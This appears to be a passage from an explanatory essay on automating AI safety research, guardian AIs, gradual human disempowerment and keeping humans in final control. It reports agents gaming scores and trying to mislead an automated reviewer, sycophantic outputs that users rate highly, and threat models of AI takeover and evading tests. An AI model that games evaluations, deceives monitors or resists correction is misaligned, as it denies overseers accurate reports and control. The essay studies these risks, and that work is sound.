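For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

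Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and they may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, so it was partly due to luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. The agents' clearest advantage was that they could try many ideas cheaply. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

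In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most relevant result for a plan to have AI systems make their successors safer. But Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit score, so the 65% could overstate the real improvement.

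The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step. None of the methods reported as best involved confirmed cheating. However, Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and reviewed the suspected cases, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agents. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score could be more difficult to catch.

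They limit their conclusion to faults that researchers can already measure. There is no test for a fault nobody has noticed, and one that appears only after days of work is slow to study. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

### Checking work that people could not have produced

People can often check an answer they could not have found, such as the solution to a very hard sudoku. Some safety research can be checked this way. For instance, researchers can rerun a training method to see whether the test score improves. But someone also has to judge what the score implies about a more capable system in situations where it could do serious harm.

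Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such judgements could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically poor.

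Review can leave behind mostly errors that are hard to find. Suppose a report has 50 ordinary errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch and correct nine in ten of the ordinary errors but only one in ten of the subtle ones. Then 5 ordinary errors and 45 subtle ones remain. Training an AI system to win the reviewers' approval teaches it to avoid the errors they notice, but not the ones they miss. The system may also make mistakes that no person would make, or rely on arguments that no person can follow.

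Combining many correct results is difficult too. Suppose a dangerous system has an even chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests miss the danger because they rest on the same false assumption, its chance of passing them all is at least 5%. AI systems that do research using the same training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and the volume of their work makes those shared assumptions harder to see.

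Other sciences have recovered from widespread errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety research might not get the chance to recover, because researchers may not discover the error until a dangerous system is in use.

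Breaking a judgement into smaller questions may help, but some of those questions will still need judgement, and somebody has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on problems that experts can judge but novices can't, or hiding errors in a body of research to see whether reviewers find them. Success with novices would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how well the methods work when nobody is an expert.

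People can hand over work to AI gradually, and Carlsmith argues that they need not hand over everything until they can no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. People could therefore stay involved for longer than a comparison of their abilities with AI's would suggest. But if each AI generation checks the next, as in nested oversight, people could approve later systems based on an early mistake.

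### A guardian with power over everyone

Building a perfectly safe AI system would not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Some people therefore propose using a superior AI system to prevent anyone in the world from doing so.

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch for dangerous technology and stop it. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. Its tasks would include ending disease and scarcity, and it would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would resist changes to its goals and would not rapidly increase its own intelligence. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, after people had had time to prepare.

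Bostrom's broader term "singleton" means a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its position. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system could be a singleton. A good singleton could end arms races because no rival could gain by cheating.

Another idea is for an AI system to carry out a single act that prevents worse systems from appearing, which safety researchers call a pivotal act. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He was illustrating roughly how powerful the system would need to be, not proposing to do it. A pivotal act seems to require less lasting power than a nanny does. But people could make new chips, so someone would have to repeat the act or keep enough control to stop them.

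The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected that a group planning to force such an outcome on the world would alarm governments and rivals, who might then race to act first. Carlsmith thinks the search for one dramatic act is misleading, because many people and AI systems making small improvements could achieve as much.

### Error, capture and permanence

Experts can make serious errors about powerful technology even after careful preparation. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, largely because they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A guardian AI built on a mistaken assumption could do harm everywhere, and people might be unable to correct it if it resisted changes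 to its goals.

A guardian could also serve the wrong people. Its builders might give themselves special access, or someone might later seize control of it. The surveillance that lets it find a secret laboratory would also let its controllers find political opponents. Even strong protection against outsiders would not stop an insider with legitimate access from misusing it this way.

The earlier arithmetic helps compare these dangers with the ones a guardian would remove. Suppose a guardian ended a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster but had a 5% chance of going permanently wrong when people switched it on. It would take about 51 years to make up for that initial risk, or about five if the yearly risk it ended were 1%. But if there were also a 0.1% chance each year that someone captured it for good, the guardian in the first example would never make up for the initial risk, because it would have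 replaced one yearly risk with an equal one.

Goertzel's time limit would reduce this exposure, but only if the system obeyed it or someone could enforce it. A temporary halt to AI development could also become permanent. Bostrom warns that leaders could keep finding reasons to postpone the launch, and that the measures used to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Where possible, he prefers a pause by the leading developer, because it would end when rivals caught up. A short lead would leave little time for safety work.

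### Can people be safe without concentrating power?

Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult. Giving everyone such a system would prevent any one person from ruling everyone else, but it would also give the system to the people most likely to misuse it.

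Nielsen describes the danger as "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could cheaply follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to discover some under present institutions, and he expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery. As a warning, he cites researchers who accidentally made the mousepox virus far more deadly. A later version could kill even vaccinated mice.

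The danger of a discovery depends partly on what defences people already have. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is immune. Missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. People can gain safety without putting a single guardian in charge if they develop good defences first and spread them widely. Carlsmith suggests cheap, rapid tests for disease, ultraviolet light that could kill germs in indoor air, and software that a computer has proved secure. Hospitals and companies could use these without a central power's permission.

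Such defences may not be enough. An AI system that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw. Nielsen also worries about "dominant recipes for ruin", which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people built. If someone discovered one, the only protection might be to suppress the knowledge or the materials, which would require some power over everyone who could use them. Nobody knows whether physics and biology allow such a recipe, so the case for concentrating power is partly based on a guess.

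International agreements could limit the danger while requiring less centralized power than a guardian would. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the threat visible in existing systems. He also warns that a developer whose AI began to improve itself could suddenly gain a lead of years, in which case power might become concentrated before governments reached an agreement.

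As long as building the most capable systems requires enormous computing centres, inspectors could enforce an agreement by watching a fairly small number of sites. But Bostrom notes that chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people, which would require much of the surveillance that makes a guardian dangerous.

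## What would people lose by handing decisions to a better judge?

A guardian AI would take power openly, and people could argue beforehand about whether to allow it. Control could also pass to AI systems through many ordinary decisions to rely on the better judge. Nobody would have to fight, and each decision might look sensible to the person who made it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives the reasoning in five steps:

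1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems can also take decisions that nobody gave them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

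The opening example is driving, where a human at the wheel may soon be a disadvantage and a rarity. Being faster or cheaper could be enough for the AI system to replace a person, even if it isn't wiser.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. The owner of a large company makes very few of its decisions but controls it as long as they can dismiss the managers. Control depends on whether people can take decisions back, and none of the five steps rules this out. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The argument therefore needs to include some process that would erode these safeguards.

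### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. The second reason is easy to overlook because this need has always existed. If AI systems could meet it better or more cheaply, people's deliberate influence would shrink too, because a strike puts no pressure on employers who don't need the workers.

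Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by doing work that companies need. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies that insisted on human approval for every AI decision might lose business to those that didn't. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do the work if the AI failed.

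People's living standards could rise even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose consumers account for 70% of spending, and most of the rest is AI-run businesses buying from one another. If consumer spending grows by 3% a year and the rest by 25%, after 20 years consumers would spend 80% more than before, but their share of the total would have fallen below 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and energy, leaving some people unable to afford necessities.

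The closest precedent for states is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens and often answers to them less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. This limits what even the worst governments can do, and automated forces would remove that limit.

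Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. AI systems could remove that limit by spreading the ideology without human followers. In a milder outcome, people might end up in a position like that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

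Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to protect people from another only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for instance, people who lived on those payments would lose their economic power over the government and become economically dependent on it. Wealthy industries can also influence the institutions meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades by swaying both lawmakers and public opinion.

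All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every system were following its instructions. It would still be a takeover by Christiano's definition if people could no longer stop or correct what the systems were doing.

### Could people keep the last word?

One objection AI Impacts lists to its own argument is that people already own software far better than they are at particular jobs and have not lost power to it. People also routinely keep authority over others who know more than they do. Shareholders appoint directors to run businesses they couldn't run themselves, and voters dismiss ministers whose briefing papers they couldn't understand.

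Economists study such relationships as principal–agent problems, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and may have different goals. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that this research gives no reason to expect disaster merely because agents get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in 2020 and found that it offers little evidence either way. Its models seldom include an agent far more capable than the principal, and they usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

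Some people also keep influence without being economically necessary. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, so many governments protect their pensions. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Institutions can therefore survive after the economic dependence that helped create them has ended.

But in all these cases, people enforce the rules. A director who ignores the shareholders faces judges, bank staff and police officers who are about as capable as the director. If AI systems did those jobs, shareholders' rights would depend on whether those systems honoured them. The analogy with experts is therefore a good reason to keep people in courts, armies and election offices, even where AI could do the work better, but it applies much less to a society that has already replaced them.

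Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, such as the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, leave out conflict. In these scenarios, each change makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could set off movements, bans or serious conflict before anyone built it.

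Events in late 2026 partly support this. Common Dreams reports a march in London against extinction by AI, and calls in the US Congress to pause advanced AI development and stop building data centres. People have evidently noticed the danger, but it is less clear that they can act together. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace whoever holds back. Resistance would work best while governments and companies still needed people's work and taxes.

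### Advice, delegation and override

How much people lose depends on the kind of authority they hand over.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How people can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | People, after hearing the system | Ignore the advice | A minister reads an AI forecast before setting taxes |
| Revocable delegation | The system, within limits that people set | Withdraw the authority | An AI system sets interest rates under a law that parliament can repeal |
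| Override | The system, against people's stated wishes | Only if the system lets them | An AI system blocks a law that voters have approved |

Advice can turn into delegation without any formal change. A minister who accepts every recommendation and couldn't explain any of them has already delegated the decision. Delegation can also become irrevocable, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then get less practice and lose the ability to do the work, until they can no longer contest the system's decisions.

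A city could let an AI system run its electricity grid under a contract that the council can cancel at a month's notice. Ten years later, the human engineers might have retired, and training new ones might take three years. The council would still have the legal right to cancel, but the city couldn't go without electricity for that long. Regular drills, in which people run the grid for a day, would reveal the problem while there was still time to fix it. They would also cost money and lower the grid's performance that day, so a city under pressure to save money might drop them.

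People can lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. It considers the loss disempowering only if people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By that standard, a city's residents could safely forget much of how to run the grid, as long as they still knew how to tell whether the system was running it well and how to replace that system.

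### Does being right give anyone authority?

The loss described so far is a loss of power, which matters most if the AI system turns out to be wrong. Suppose instead that its decisions were better. The philosopher David Estlund considers the human version of this case in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones those are. But he denies that those people should therefore rule, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

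Being right that a patient needs an operation doesn't entitle a doctor to operate if the patient refuses. Politics adds a difficulty, because one person's choice binds everybody else. Estlund thinks political power is legitimate only if people could accept its justification from any reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Any test for wisdom might also favour groups with biases that nobody has detected. But he also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance.

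The philosopher John Danaher applied this argument to computers in a 2016 article, *The Threat of Algocracy*. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms constrain and shape how people live together. He worried about decisions that people can't understand, even when the results are good. A citizen who loses a benefit can challenge a bad reason, but can do little to challenge a calculation that no human understands. Danaher considered requiring human review and improving people's own abilities, but doubted that either would fully solve the problem. A wider gap between AI and human abilities would make it worse, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a decision can only approve or block it blindly.

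Others think very high stakes can outweigh consent. In *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (2017), John Halstead argues that nearly all theorists of democracy already accept undemocratic procedures when they are needed to prevent terribly bad or unjust outcomes. Many people, for example, want judges to strike down a law that persecutes a minority, even if most voters support it. If an AI system could reliably foresee that a popular policy would kill millions, it would be hard to insist that the vote must stand.

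This is a good argument for preventing a particular disaster, but a weaker one for giving a system permanent power to overrule people. Judges explain their decisions, and later judges or a constitutional amendment can reverse them. An AI error that nobody could reverse would itself be a disaster. In most cases, people would also be relying on the system's own claim that the stakes justified overruling them.

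Voters' consent would not be enough to justify a permanent handover, because their children would live under an arrangement they had never accepted and couldn't repeal. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. The argument is stronger when people give away the freedom of others.

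### Telling a better judge from a persuasive one

All of this assumes people can tell that the system has better judgment than they do. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra, who compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child must hire an adult to run it and can use interviews, trial periods and references, but a dishonest candidate may know how to pass all of these checks.

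Suppose that half the candidates are honest and that nine in ten honest candidates pass the child's tests. What a pass is worth then depends on how many dishonest candidates also pass:

| Dishonest candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate who passed is honest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the tests are worthless because the child would do as well by picking a name at random. The more the candidates outclass the child, the closer the child's situation is to that row. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help if dishonest candidates passed them as often as honest ones. People have some advantages over the child, since they can study copies of an AI system, look at its internal workings and sometimes check its answers exactly.

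User approval is an especially poor test. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over moral judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

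The study mostly measured potential harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which had access to the data but also an interest in the result. The finding about approval is still a warning for developers, because training on human preferences could produce an adviser that gains people's trust by telling them what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage this.

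### Leaving the final decision to people

Anthropic's answer to the problem of proof is in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it published in January 2026 and uses to train its models. The document asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid being stopped or retrained.

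The central reason is that people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. A model with subtly bad values could be as confident as one with good values, so a rule that let confident models resist would let both resist. Anthropic compares four cases:

| | Model accepts oversight | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little | Things may go well, but by luck |
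| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | Possible catastrophe |

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of having good values and that oversight would prevent any disaster. Accepting oversight is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as the loss from holding back a good model. That is easy to believe of a chatbot, but it is harder to be sure about a system that could end a pandemic while its overseers hesitated, because the loss from holding it back (the top left of the table) might be large.

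In the off-switch game, a machine that was certain of its goal had no reason to defer to fallible people. Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to value safety for its own sake, whether or not Claude accepts the argument for it. The company doesn't want complete obedience either, because a fully obedient model would be only as good as the people giving it orders. It plans to give its models more independence as ways of establishing trust improve. It also admits that its whole approach may be wrong, and that it may be restricting a trustworthy model in ways it would regret if it could verify that the model was trustworthy.

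Some critics think that Anthropic leaves too much to Claude's judgement. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that several acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, which the commenter sums up as making models obey orders. A model that cared about the long-term good of the world would have more reason to get around its overseers than one that cared only about today's instructions, because it might conclude that it had to do so to protect that good. Anthropic observes that training in a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so teaching a model to refuse some orders might make it more willing to resist others. But a purely obedient model would help whoever controlled it to seize power, which is one of the catastrophes that Anthropic most wants to avoid.

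Estlund's question of who made someone the boss also applies to the AI's overseer. When Claude's users, business customers and Anthropic disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and says Claude need not defer to anyone who steals it or to employees who bypass those processes. But the public did not choose Anthropic, and its arrangement keeps AI under human control without giving most people a share in that control.

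### Rejecting a handover

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wants technology that gives everyone more agency and believes it is possible. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe. But he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

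The economist Jakub Growiec begins with the same difficulty but is more pessimistic. He considers it completely unrealistic to expect people to control a superintelligence. A system that needed human permission for each important step could develop only as fast as people think, so he expects competition to favour one that didn't. Once machines could do everything without human help, people's place in the world would depend on whether the superintelligence cared about them for their own sake, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that it would.

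Growiec doesn't welcome this outcome. He thinks people will always want control over their own future, and he would rather see developers delay superintelligence, or never build it, than launch one they can't trust. He and Wang therefore agree that control would be very hard to keep and that people shouldn't give it away, but they disagree about whether anyone can change course. Wang wrote in a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever. Growiec expects commercial and military rivalry to overwhelm most leaders' intentions.

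Growiec may be too fatalistic. He mentions that countries removed lead from petrol and replaced the refrigerator chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, despite commercial interests. Those cases were easier, though, because manufacturers had workable substitutes to sell. A weakness of Wang's position is that he doesn't say what the alternative path would be. His second post mentions Mark Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of building AI that improves itself. This might slow the growth of the capability gap, but it would also speed up the everyday delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who criticised Wang's post, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate an agreement that includes China. He wants democratic governments to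 decide what happens next, after broad public debate.
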